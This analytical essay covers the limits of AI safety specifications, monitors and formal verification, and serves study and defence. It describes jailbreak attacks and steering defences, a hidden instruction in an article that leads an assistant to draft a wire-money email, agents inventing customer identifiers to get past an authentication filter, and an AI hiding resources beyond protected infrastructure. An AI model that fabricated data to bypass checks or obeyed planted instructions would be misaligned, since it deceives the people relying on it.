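The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, studied what happens when images do not reveal failure. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine a vault that protects a diamond. A planner searches for sequences of actions, guided by a predictor that forecasts what the vault's camera will show. Some sequences let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. The forecast video looks fine. A second network, the *reporter*, must therefore answer whether the diamond is there, using the predictor's internal state. The argument against simply training one runs as follows:

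1. The predictor's internal state contains the answer even when the camera is fooled.
2. People can supply correct labels only for cases they are able to judge.
3. Two reporters fit all those labels equally well. One translates the internal state into a statement about the diamond. The other works out what a person watching the video would believe.
4. The labels therefore do not determine which reporter training produces, and the two disagree in exactly the cases where the camera misleads people.

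The first premise may be false, because a predictor might forecast the video without representing the diamond at all. In that case no reporter can succeed, and the problem is the older one of missing information.

The third premise has attracted more replies. One is that training tends to favour simpler solutions, and reporting a fact sounds simpler than imitating a human observer. The Center answers that the predictor's variables may be so unlike human ones that translating them is harder than imitating the observer. It looks for worst cases, and drops a proposed training method as soon as it can describe a plausible way for the method to fail. A reader can accept the counterexample and still doubt that real networks resemble it.

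Some evidence supports the doubt. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained language models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and trained linear classifiers on the models' internal activations. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the performance lost in the untruthful contexts, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those it had learned from, so the correct answer remained easy to read from the activations. But this was an easier test than a predictor whose concepts nobody has catalogued, because the researchers had planted the error themselves and the models had learned the right answers in the same training.

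John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) concerns an earlier step, which is what the labels refer to. People care about things they never observe, such as whether a stranger's child got home. What they value is therefore a function of variables in their own model of the world, and their observations are only evidence about those variables. They also want the outcome itself, so a convincing lie about it would not be enough. A machine that predicts the same observations may have no variable corresponding to the one they care about. In that case, the specification has nothing in the machine to refer to, however many labels people provide.

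Wentworth and David Lorell have since found conditions under which a counterpart must exist (*Natural Latents*, 2025). Let X and Y be two sets of observations, say from a camera and a radar, and suppose the person and the machine assign the same probability to every combination of them. The person's variable c must be recoverable from X alone and from Y alone. The machine's variable m must account for everything X and Y have in common, so that given m, X provides no further information about Y. Then m determines c. Fixing the value of m makes X and Y independent. Since c is a function of X and also of Y, it is then independent of itself, which is possible only if it has a single value.

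Wentworth and Lorell extend the result to conditions that hold approximately. A lorry in the lane plausibly meets them, because camera and radar each reveal it. The concept "about to step out" fails them, because the radar registers nothing until the child moves, and the camera may show only a shoe below the van. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the machine's variables to determine that concept.

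Even a correct link between a concept and a variable holds only within one model. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent whose goal is defined over the states of its model. The agent may replace that model with a better one, whose states need not match the old ones. The goal is then undefined until something translates it into the new model's states.

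De Blanc proposes finding probabilistic maps between the old and new states that make the two models' dynamics agree as closely as possible. The agent then values each new state according to the old states it maps to. But the maps depend on how states behave, which may have little to do with why people value them. A cardboard box and a child standing still both block the lane and stay where they are. A map that preserves only the car's dynamics can treat them as interchangeable, so if the old specification allowed the car to nudge a box, the translated one may allow it to nudge a child.

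An engineer can avoid this problem by freezing the model, as designers of certified systems usually do, so that the labels, thresholds and proofs all refer to one fixed encoder. After any retraining, the engineer must check again whether the specified region matches the intended concept, because a threshold calibrated for the old latents has no meaning for the new ones.

### How search strains the gap

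A small gap between the specified region and the intended concept might be tolerable if the system rarely enters it, but how often it does depends on how it chooses its actions.

Suppose 0.1 per cent of the plans inside the safe region are harmful. A system that picks one at random does harm one time in a thousand. A planner that generates 1,000 independent candidates has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of generating at least one harmful plan. Whether it picks a harmful plan depends on the score. The table gives the probability that the highest-scoring plan is harmful. The middle row is for normally distributed scores with the same spread for harmful and harmless plans.

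| Effect of harm on the score | 1,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Raises the average by one standard deviation | 1.6% | 7.6% |
| Puts the plan above every harmless one | 63% | Almost 100% |

More search increases the risk if harm improves the score even slightly, although the share of harmful plans in the region stays the same. Search does not increase the risk if harm has no effect on the score. For the car, the score might be journey time. Driving fast past parked vans saves time, and the specification about stationary objects permits it, so a planner that minimises journey time will find it even when the planner and the filter both work correctly.

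The vault example has the same structure. A randomly chosen sequence of actions would hardly ever place a picture in front of the camera, but a planner that scores sequences by how good the video looks may well select one that does.

Random samples understate this risk. A test of 1,000 random plans might find one harmful plan, a rate of 0.1 per cent. That figure would be correct for random plans, but the rate among the plans the system carries out could be several hundred times higher.

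### Remedies and their price

The most direct remedy is a smaller region. Suppose the designer assumes that somebody may step out 6 m ahead of the car at any parked vehicle, and that the car takes half a second to react. The car's speed v must then satisfy v/2 + v²/12 ≤ 6, which limits it to 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h. For a child who steps out 3 m ahead, the limit is 3.7 m/s. No positive speed is safe if a child steps out directly in front of the bumper, so the designer has to leave some cases out and should say which.

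The A320's rule was conservative about deploying spoilers in flight, and this delayed their deployment on the runway. Where both acting and failing to act can cause harm, shrinking the set of states in which the system may act reduces the risk of harm from acting but increases the risk of harm from failing to act.

A second specification can catch what the first one misses. If it excludes nine in ten of the remaining harmful plans, their share falls from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent. The probability that a planner with 1,000 candidates has a harmful one among them then falls from 63 to 9.5 per cent, but with 10,000 candidates it is 63 per cent again. The second specification therefore offsets only a tenfold increase in search, and computing power is cheap compared with careful specification. The calculation holds only if the second specification misses different plans from the first. Two classifiers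 trained on the same labels may miss the same plans, much as one cause in Warsaw defeated both the strut test and the wheel test.

Human review brings in the intended concept directly, since the reviewer can recognise a harm that nobody wrote down. It becomes less reliable when the planner can keep submitting plans after a rejection. Suppose a planner generates 100,000 plans, about 100 of them harmful, and ranks the harmful ones highest. A reviewer rejects each harmful plan independently with probability 90 per cent, and after every rejection the planner submits the next. The chance that the reviewer rejects all 100 is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 per cent. If the process ends at the first rejection, the chance that a harmful plan gets through is 10 per cent. If the reviewer sees only the forecast video, the picture in front of the lens will fool the reviewer too.

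Specifications may improve if engineers treat them as something to design and maintain. Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, argue that work on AI oversight has neglected this. They imagine an assistant that drafts client briefings from news reports. An attacker hides an instruction in an article, the assistant drafts an email advising the client to wire money, and a busy manager sends it. The logs record everything, and the assistant uses only its permitted tool. The system lacks a rule that content from the news feed may inform a summary but may not produce recommendations to the client.

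Kumar and Jha propose six principles for specifications. Experts in the relevant field should be able to write them, and it should be possible to combine specifications from different teams. Terms should mean the same thing in every specification, and specifications should allow for adversaries. Every decision should be traceable to a particular version of a rule, and somebody should have the authority to change that rule. These principles would help an organisation find and repair a bad rule, but they would not show that a rule is missing. Kumar and Jha's example is easy to specify partly because they wrote the rule after inventing the failure. Applying the rule also requires deciding what counts as a recommendation, which may require a classifier and bring back the problem of unlabelled cases.

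Their prototype, CARMA, checks software agents that process data, and it uses a single specification for enforcement, evaluation and alarms. This keeps the three consistent, but it has a drawback they do not discuss, which is that any harm missing from the specification is also missing from the tests. Their framework does send incidents back to the people who maintain the rules, but somebody has to notice such an incident by other means.

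Engineers can also keep the specification and change the environment so that the assumption holds. After the Warsaw accident, the investigators recommended studying an emergency override, because the crew couldn't overrule the computer. Leyman had heard informally that Airbus made a different change, reducing some of the wings' lift immediately on touchdown. This presses the wheels onto the runway, so an aircraft that has landed is more likely to compress its struts. A town can do something similar for the braking car by putting a railing along the kerb.

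## Safe regions for language models and agents

Because no formula separates harmful text from harmless text, researchers who apply control theory to language models learn the safe region from labelled examples, as with the robot that must not spill a bag. The engineered state is the model's hidden state, a vector that changes with each new token, and a classifier trained to detect harmful responses serves as the barrier function. The controller edits the vector before the model picks its next token.

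### BarrierSteer

Tran and colleagues built BarrierSteer, released in February 2026, using jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model produce harmful text. They ran nine known attack methods on four small open models, and an automated judge labelled each response safe or unsafe. They recorded the hidden state at layer 20 for every token, about 2.75 million vectors per model, and gave each vector the label of the whole response, so even a harmless opening sentence is labelled unsafe if the response is unsafe.

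Four neural networks, b₁ to b₄, learn from these vectors. Training penalises a safe vector if any of the four values is negative, and an unsafe vector unless at least one value is clearly negative. A formula then merges them into one smooth function:

B = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁) + … + e^(−κb₄)).

B never exceeds the lowest of the four values, so all four are nonnegative whenever B ≥ 0. The constant κ controls how close B is to that lowest value.

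Suppose the latest token has moved the vector from hₜ₋₁ to hₜ, and B(hₜ) is negative. BarrierSteer computes the step u that is closest to the model's own step, hₜ − hₜ₋₁, and satisfies the barrier inequality

∇B(hₜ)·u ≥ −αB(hₜ),

where ∇B is the gradient of B. The solution keeps the model's step and adds just enough movement along the gradient. The vector hₜ₋₁ + u then replaces hₜ.

For a flat boundary with a gradient of length 1, let α be 0.01, the value in the main experiments. If one token would lower B from 0.3 to −0.5, the inequality instead requires B to rise by at least 0.005, so the corrected vector has B = 0.305. If the token would lower B from −0.3 to −0.5, the corrected value is −0.295, which is still outside the region.

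The theorem assumes that B is smooth and that, over a single step, the hidden state moves at the rate u. Under these assumptions, a vector inside the region stays inside. For a vector outside, the violation shrinks to at most e^(−α) of its previous size, a reduction of at least about 1 per cent at this setting. Even if that bound applied at every token, halving a violation could take 69 tokens. The theorem does not describe how the language model computes its next vector, which BarrierSteer checks when it arrives.

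Tokens also move the vector in jumps, which can make the correction fail when the boundary is curved. For example, suppose the state h is one-dimensional and B = h² − 1, so that every value between −1 and 1 is unsafe. One token could move the state from −1.2 to 0.5, where B is −0.75. At that point B increases as the state moves right, so the model's own step already satisfies the inequality. BarrierSteer would make no correction, and the state would stay in the unsafe region. The proof treats the step as a smooth flow that obeys the inequality throughout, but the algorithm checks the inequality only at the end of the step.

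Tran and colleagues tested the method on 80 harmful requests absent from the training data, using the same nine attack methods. They also used an adaptive attack, which optimises its prompts against the defended model and was not used in training. Each cell below gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded with no defence, with the older safety polytope and with BarrierSteer.

| Model | Nine known attacks | Adaptive attack |
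|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 / 8.0 / 0.0 | 70 / 67 / 53 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 / 23.9 / 0.8 | 74 / 70 / 20 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 / 6.9 / 1.3 | 72 / 76 / 2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 / 5.4 / 0.7 | 62 / 63 / 25 |

The effect on usefulness was mostly small. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by less than 0.1 points for three models and fell by 1.7 for Ministral. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by between 0.6 and 4 points. But Qwen's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 24.9 to 13.0 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that utility was preserved. Making the steering ten times weaker did not restore the accuracy. Two simpler methods of editing hidden states caused almost the same drop as the polytope, so the cause may be something all three share.

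Stronger steering has clearer drawbacks. When Tran and colleagues raised α to 1 on Qwen, the adaptive attack succeeded only 3 per cent of the time, but the model refused 77 per cent of harmless prompts and its MMLU score fell from 55.7 to 37.8.

### Polytopes and conversations

The safety polytope comes from Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*. A small encoder turns the hidden state into a list of features z, and the safe region is the set where

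φₖ·z ≤ ξₖ for every k from 1 to K.

Each inequality defines a flat facet of the polytope, with a learned direction φₖ and threshold ξₖ. When a hidden state violates an inequality, an optimiser searches for the nearest hidden state that satisfies them all. This takes about 190 milliseconds per corrected token with 100 optimisation steps, compared with 2.4 milliseconds for BarrierSteer's formula. The paper contains no proof about how the hidden state changes from one token to the next. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) uses the same polytope to classify hidden states.

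Flat facets are easier to interpret. Although Chen and colleagues supplied only safe and unsafe labels, some facets came to respond to particular subjects, such as kidnapping or bullying. In their own tests, the polytope cut the success rate of attacks on Ministral from 55.8 to 3.3 per cent. Tran and colleagues, using different training data, later measured a much higher rate of 23.9 per cent. Chen and colleagues also report that Ministral often produced incoherent text under attack. A judge of harmful content will normally count these useless answers as successful defences.

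Both methods act within one response, but an attacker can spread a request over a conversation. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) models the conversation as a system that advances one step per turn. A sentence encoder converts each user message into a vector uₖ, and a trained network updates the conversation's state, xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ). A second network predicts the score from 1 to 5 that GPT-4o, acting as a judge, would give the next reply. Its output s(xₖ₋₁, uₖ) is the probability of an unsafe score minus the probability of the most likely safe score. A filter blocks the message if s + η ≥ 0, where η is a safety margin.

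Hu and colleagues turn this predictor into a barrier function by taking its highest value over every reasonable next message. They prove that the conversation stays safe if this worst case is acceptable now and remains so after any such message. Nobody can list every reasonable message, so in training they assume that messages from three known attack methods are the worst ones. In use, the filter checks only whether the message that has arrived looks safe. It does not establish that no later message could succeed as an attack.

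In one example, a user asks about heist films for five turns and then requests a plan for a robbery. The predictor scored that request 0.0002, and the filter blocked it. A substitute question about a scene in a film scored −0.0009 and passed. Because the scores differ so little, the filter is sensitive to the margin, η. Raising η from 0 to 0.001 lowered the success rate of one attack on Llama-3-8B from 12 to 4 per cent, but it also cut the model's MMLU score from 64.5 to 46.7, because the filter blocked ordinary exam questions. With the larger margin, the three attacks succeeded against GPT-4o in 3.5, 26 and 32.5 per cent of cases, down from 60, 56.5 and 72.5.

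### From a safe hidden state to a harmless output

Suppose the hidden state stays in the learned region for an entire response. The conclusion that the output is harmless needs four more premises:

1. The hidden state captures what the model will write next.
2. If the state stays in the region, the judge would pass the response.
3. This remains true for prompts unlike those in training.
4. A response that the judge would pass does no harm.

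BarrierSteer reads one vector, the latest token's hidden state at layer 20. Two runs that share this vector lie on the same fiber, in the terms used earlier, but can still continue differently because the layers above also use stored results from every earlier token. Tran and colleagues accordingly limit their guarantee to hidden states, not the generated text.

Classifier error matters more for steering than for detection. The polytope classified between 84 and 91 per cent of test examples correctly, depending on the model. A detector with that accuracy misclassifies some of the text it is given. Steering moves a flagged vector to a nearby point that the classifier labels safe, which can be a point that no real text produced in training. The classifier is extrapolating there, so the vector may have crossed the boundary without much change in what the model goes on to write. Accuracy on ordinary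 examples is therefore weak evidence of how well steering will work. For Llama2, an ordinary neural network classified 97 per cent of examples correctly, compared with 91 per cent for the polytope, yet Chen and colleagues found that steering with the network gave a weaker defence.

On Gemma, BarrierSteer stopped all nine known attacks, even for harmful requests that were new to it. The adaptive attack still succeeded 53 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 23 points between training runs. The zero success rate in the table applies only to those nine attacks, and an attacker can use a different one.

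The judge may also be wrong, and the usual tests would not reveal the error. Tran and colleagues used the same automated classifier to label the training responses and to score the defence, and Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o for both. If the judge misses some kind of harm, the barrier learns to permit it and the test counts the result as safe.

Even a perfect judge of texts would not establish the last premise. A locksmith and a burglar may ask the same question about drilling out a lock and receive the same answer. The prompt and response are identical, so the hidden states are too, and any safe region defined over those states must include both cases or exclude both. Information about the user might distinguish the cases, but the engineered state would have to be redefined to include it.

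Harm can also depend on what the user already has. *One Turn Too Late* describes attackers who spread a harmful aim over several innocent-looking turns. It proposes finding the earliest turn at which delivering the reply would make the whole interaction sufficient for harmful action. A state that covers the conversation can help, but not if the user collects the pieces from separate accounts or different models.

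### Predicting an agent's next states

When a language model acts through tools or a robot, the harm often lies in the state of the world rather than in any text. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent by true-or-false statements called predicates. For example, a household agent must not stay out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The designer chooses three predicates, whose values form the engineered state: the stove is on, the agent is in the kitchen, and the time limit has passed.

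ProbGuard then learns how the agent tends to move between these states:

1. Record runs of the agent and convert each moment into predicate values.
2. Count the transitions. In the stove example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned it on next in 31 of them, so the estimated probability is 31/184, or 17 per cent.
3. Add one to the count of every transition that the designer considers possible, so that a rare event does not get a probability of zero.
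4. While the agent runs, use the resulting Markov chain to calculate the probability of never reaching the unsafe state from the current one.
5. Intervene if that probability is below a threshold θ, either by stopping the agent or by adding a warning to its prompt.

A statistical theorem gives the number of runs needed for the calculated probability to lie within ε of the true one with confidence 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues estimate that the driving models need between 185 and 1,016 runs. The household models need between 530 and 100,000 because they use a stronger form of the theorem that covers every property at once. The experiments used 30 runs per scenario or task. The figure of 185 matches the standard formula ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), which gives an ε of 0.25 for 30 runs. A calculated safety probability of 0.7 would then be compatible with a true probability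 anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95. The researchers say they were testing the models' usefulness, not certifying them.

In the household tests, the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

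Warning the agent worked much better than stopping it. Warning removed almost two-thirds of the unsafe runs and kept four-fifths of the completed tasks, because the agent could turn off the stove and carry on.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also applied ProbGuard to Apollo, a driving system that is not based on a language model. In seven simulated scenarios, ProbGuard warned of every traffic violation or collision in advance, by up to 38.7 seconds. The longest warning came at θ = 0.7, but at that threshold the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe run, so its alarms did not distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones. At θ = 0.5 the false-alarm rate was 75 per cent. At θ = 0.3 there were no false alarms, and the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds ahead. The shortest was less than the roughly 100 milliseconds the monitor takes to compute its answer.

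### One missing predicate

The theorem assumes that the agent's future depends only on the current predicate values. The stove example does not quite fit this assumption. The values are the same after one minute away from the kitchen as after nine: stove on, agent away, limit not passed. The calculated risk is therefore the same, although the agent has nine minutes left to return in the first case and one in the second. For traffic rules with a deadline, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues add a countdown to the state, which solves this particular problem.

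An invented log shows the general difficulty. An office agent has to archive a project folder and then delete the original. The designer monitors three predicates: a backup exists, the folder is gone, and work has been lost. The third defines the unsafe state. The final column shows a predicate the designer left out.

| Step | Run A | Run B | Backup exists | Folder gone | Edited since backup (A / B) |
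|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edits the report | Reads the report | No | No | – |
| 2 | Makes a backup | Makes a backup | Yes | No | No / No |
| 3 | Reads the report | Edits the report | Yes | No | No / Yes |
| 4 | Deletes the folder | Deletes the folder | Yes | Yes | No / Yes |

Run A is harmless, while Run B destroys the only copy of the edit. The monitored predicates are identical in both runs until after the deletion, so a verifier with the rule "delete only after a backup" would approve both.

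Suppose the training data contain 90 runs like A and 10 like B. After step 3, the Markov chain gives both runs a 90 per cent chance of staying safe, when the true figures are 100 per cent for A and zero for B. The monitor lets both proceed if its threshold is 0.9 or lower, and otherwise stops both. Another 10,000 runs in the same proportions would only make the 90 per cent estimate more precise. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their bound covers estimation errors but not an inadequate choice of predicates.

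Adding the predicate "edited since backup" separates the runs at step 3, before the deletion. But each extra predicate can double the number of states, and the designer has to think of it first. If a state leads to harm in some recorded runs but not in others, an engineer can look for a missing predicate by comparing the histories that led to that state.

### How common such guarantees are

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement for language-model agents, published between 2022 and 2026. Thirteen used temporal logic, four used theorem proving, and only ProbGuard used a probabilistic model. Nine relied on heuristics, such as a second language model as judge, which provide no formal guarantee. The counts are approximate, since a repeat search found ten eligible papers the first had missed.

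The scope of a guarantee depends on when the check happens. Fifteen studies check a plan before the agent acts. Most of these need a finite workflow fixed in advance, but many agents decide their next step from what they have just observed. Eight studies check at run time, and their guarantees cover single actions or short sequences. The verified systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions, but a long programming task can take hundreds.

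The formal rules that language models write are often wrong. On a benchmark where models write planning problems in a formal language, GPT-4o's syntax was valid 96 per cent of the time, but it captured the intended meaning in only 25 per cent of cases. The best specially trained model captured it in 34 per cent. A verifier can correctly approve a plan against a faulty translation, which gives false assurance.

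Blocking unsafe actions may also fail to make agents complete their tasks safely and correctly. In one study of customer-service agents, a filter stopped up to 94 per cent of forbidden actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. When the filter blocked one route, the agents invented customer identifiers to get past the authentication check. Again a predicate is missing, here one that tests whether an identifier is genuine. Of seven verification and enforcement systems that Dantas and colleagues compared, six do not check this, and the seventh does so only in part.

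That result comes from a single study of two open models. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for it "very low", the same grade they give to seven of the field's nine main claims. Agent-C, another system, had a better outcome by intervening differently. It restricts the model while the model is writing a tool call, so that the model produces a permitted call instead of having a forbidden one rejected. With GPT-5, compliance with the formal rules rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent, and task completion rose from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent.

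Proofs are also scarce for physical systems that language models help to run. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) call the widespread lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem. They recommend that the language model adjust only goals and limits, every few seconds or minutes, while a certified controller runs the fast loop. This arrangement still needs a bound on the error in the model's settings, and Du and Chan note that surveys of the separate application areas all list that bound as missing.

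## The dispute over how much such proofs can assure

On 5 October 1960 an American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported the rising moon as a large Soviet missile attack. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith used the case in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) to argue that a proof would not have helped, because the designers had not thought of the moon and would have left it out of the specification too.

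Smith argued that a proof of "correctness" shows only that two descriptions agree, the program and a statement of what the program should do. Both describe a model of the world, in this case one made up of missiles, flight paths and radar echoes. Any usable model leaves most things out, but the machine acts in the world, where those things are still present. Logicians have a theory of how descriptions relate to models, but Smith saw no comparable theory of how models relate to the world.

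Transfer theorems partly supply the theory Smith found missing, since they quantify the misfit between model and system. But the "physical state" in such a theorem is itself a list of variables. The cartpole in Lutkus and colleagues' work has four, so the theorem relates a two-variable model to a four-variable one. Whether four variables are enough to describe an actual cart must be settled by measurement, and Smith's argument applies unchanged to that question.

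Another philosopher, James Fetzer, went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He distinguished an algorithm, which is a logical structure, from a program running on a machine, which causes physical events. Logicians can prove what an algorithm does, but only experience can support the prediction that a particular chip will do the same. Fetzer concluded that people who spoke of verifying programs were confusing the two.

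Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal to protest, calling Fetzer's article ill-informed and dangerous. They complained in part that he had misdescribed what people in verification claimed. But John Dobson and Brian Randell argued in *Program Verification: Public Image and Private Reality* (1989) that outsiders had heard something different from what experts understood among themselves. The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), treated such proofs as applied mathematics, where the error is to confuse the model with the thing modelled. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also reasons about a model, and few people think the calculation is worthless.

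A more practical reply was to extend the proof to the layers beneath the program. *An Approach to Systems Verification* (Bevier, Hunt and colleagues, 1989) described a stack of verified layers, from a small programming language down to a microprocessor design, in which each layer's assumptions were theorems about the layer below. The stack ended at a logical description of the processor. Fetzer's argument still applies below that point, but far less can go wrong there than in a program whose compiler nobody has checked.

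An older objection comes from *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), which argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading, teaching and reusing its proof, and that nobody would do this for the long, dull proofs that programs need. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) returns to the subject because AI agents now write programs that their owners do not fully understand, which creates a need for some other assurance, and because these agents also make the proofs easier to produce.

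Machine checking has largely answered the objection about readers. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, runs to 17.4 million lines in the proof language Lean, and that six checking programs accept it although no human has read it. People still have to read the statement being proved. That statement is a few lines built on standard definitions for the Riemann hypothesis, but it is much longer for a piece of software or an AI system acting in a city.

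### World model, specification, verifier

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro base their case for guaranteed AI safety on proofs being easier to check than to find. Finding a proof may take superhuman ability, but a short program can check it line by line, and no system, however capable, can prove a false theorem. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write software or design machines, as long as it also supplied a proof that the result met their requirements. Computers would not run anything that came without one. The safety filter on the braking car works in the same way, accepting any command from any driver if the command passes its test.

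*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) developed this into a research programme with three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

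Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component on a scale, which for world models runs from a black-box simulator learned from data up to a model proved to be a sound abstraction of fundamental physics. They state the guarantee relative to the world model, so they already grant Smith's main point. The remaining dispute is over what anyone can model, and how well.

### Which premises the critics accept

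Both sides accept that a checked proof is valid whoever wrote it. Whether AI can produce such proofs easily now matters little to the dispute. In 2024 Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and progress has since gone well beyond that forecast.

They disagree about the AI system itself. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. Treating its rounded numbers as exact real numbers would simplify the task but make the conclusions irrelevant. Hatfield-Dodds is not hostile to the field, and he maintains Hypothesis, a tool used by about a million developers to search for inputs that make a program violate a stated property.

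Tegmark and Omohundro can concede most of this, because they plan to check what the network produces rather than the network itself. Hatfield-Dodds replies that explicit software will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using networks for those tasks and the risks there will remain. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a tool that only gives advice becomes an agent as soon as somebody runs it in a loop and carries out each answer.

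The sharpest disagreement is over the world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, thinks the proposal goes far beyond the modelling that structural engineers use to estimate tolerances for buildings and bridges, because it also promises formal guarantees. He objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to prove things. He also argues that the threats that worry people most are the hardest to model, and that a prediction needs accurate data on the starting conditions as well as rules.

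Omohundro replied that the fundamental rules are known. The Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything in ordinary human experience, at energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts. A chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. Engineering disciplines have their own formal models, based on that physics and on experiment, and some researchers are already writing theirs in Lean.

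Even if all of that is true, it does not provide a usable world model. Supercomputers can simulate about two of the particles in an atomic nucleus directly from the theory of quarks, and an oxygen nucleus has 16. To model water, physicists make a series of approximations, each suited to one kind of problem, and check them against experiments. Someone who knew only the fundamental theory would struggle to predict the forms that ice takes under pressure. So although the laws may be complete, most of the models that engineers rely on still rest on measurement. The laws also do not determine the starting conditions. Even with a perfect model of how rubber grips tarmac, a car would still have to detect whether the road ahead is wet.

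Omohundro's other, stronger reply is that engineers can design a system so that its safety is provable, and discard designs for which they find no proof. They therefore don't need a method that can verify every program, which critics often cite theorems to show is impossible. The car's safety proof is short because its controller is always allowed to brake. A controller without that option would have made the proof harder and the car worse. This approach is limited, though, because engineers can't design the pedestrians the car encounters.

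The same limit affects the specification. To prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, an engineer needs a description of the program and the machine. Proving that it will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server also requires a description of that server and every other one the program might reach, because this property depends on the systems around the program. The messages that trigger the bug may all look ordinary.

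Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that machines which synthesise DNA should have to prove each product safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds calls this a request for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists have not even identified much of the genetic material inside people. A machine could easily carry a proof that it never makes any sequence on a fixed list of known pathogens. That proof would be worth having, but it would not show that a product is safe for humans, because a new pathogen would not be on the list.

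In his exchange with Dickson, Omohundro described the narrower aim of protecting infrastructure so that attackers of a specified kind cannot break specified rules, such as the rule that a chip never leaks its cryptographic keys. Dickson's objections are much weaker against this aim than against a proof that an AI will do no harm. Omohundro also conceded that an AI could hide and gather resources outside the protected infrastructure, which he called a potentially huge issue.

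A certificate also has to apply to the particular machine being used. Dickson argues that no file can establish this, so a buyer would have to keep inspecting the hardware. Omohundro proposes hardware designed to protect itself, with sensors whose behaviour is also provable. That reduces the number of inspections, but somebody still has to confirm that the factory built the hardware as designed.

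Hatfield-Dodds's general complaint is that a world model moves the problem without solving it, because its builder must still convince people that it matches reality. He would prefer researchers to spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why. Threat modelling and proof overlap more than he suggests. Nobody can write a good specification without threat modelling, and a proof then covers cases that no list of threats checks individually. The braking proof, for example, holds at every speed and distance, while a designer who had only thought hard about collisions could still have made an arithmetic error at one of them.

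Some of the proposal's supporters also treat the specification as a separate problem. Tegmark, Bengio and Russell helped prepare the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities for AI safety. Its section on trustworthy systems separates defining a system's purpose from assessing whether the system works as specified.

### Bugs in verified software

Software is the most favourable case for guarantees, because a program's surroundings are largely software too. Even there, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). Each system coordinates computers that exchange messages. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

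None of the 16 bugs was in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code connecting the verified part to the operating system, for instance where the proof assumed file or network behavior that the real machine did not provide. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools. The researchers then built a testing kit for the boundaries between verified and unverified parts, and it could detect 13 of the bugs automatically.

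A case from April 2026 follows the same pattern. Ten AI agents had written and verified lean-zip, a program that compresses files. One of the main theorems establishes that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes how its author gave the code to a Claude agent, with the theorems and documentation removed so that the agent would not know it was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to try to make it crash. In 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code.

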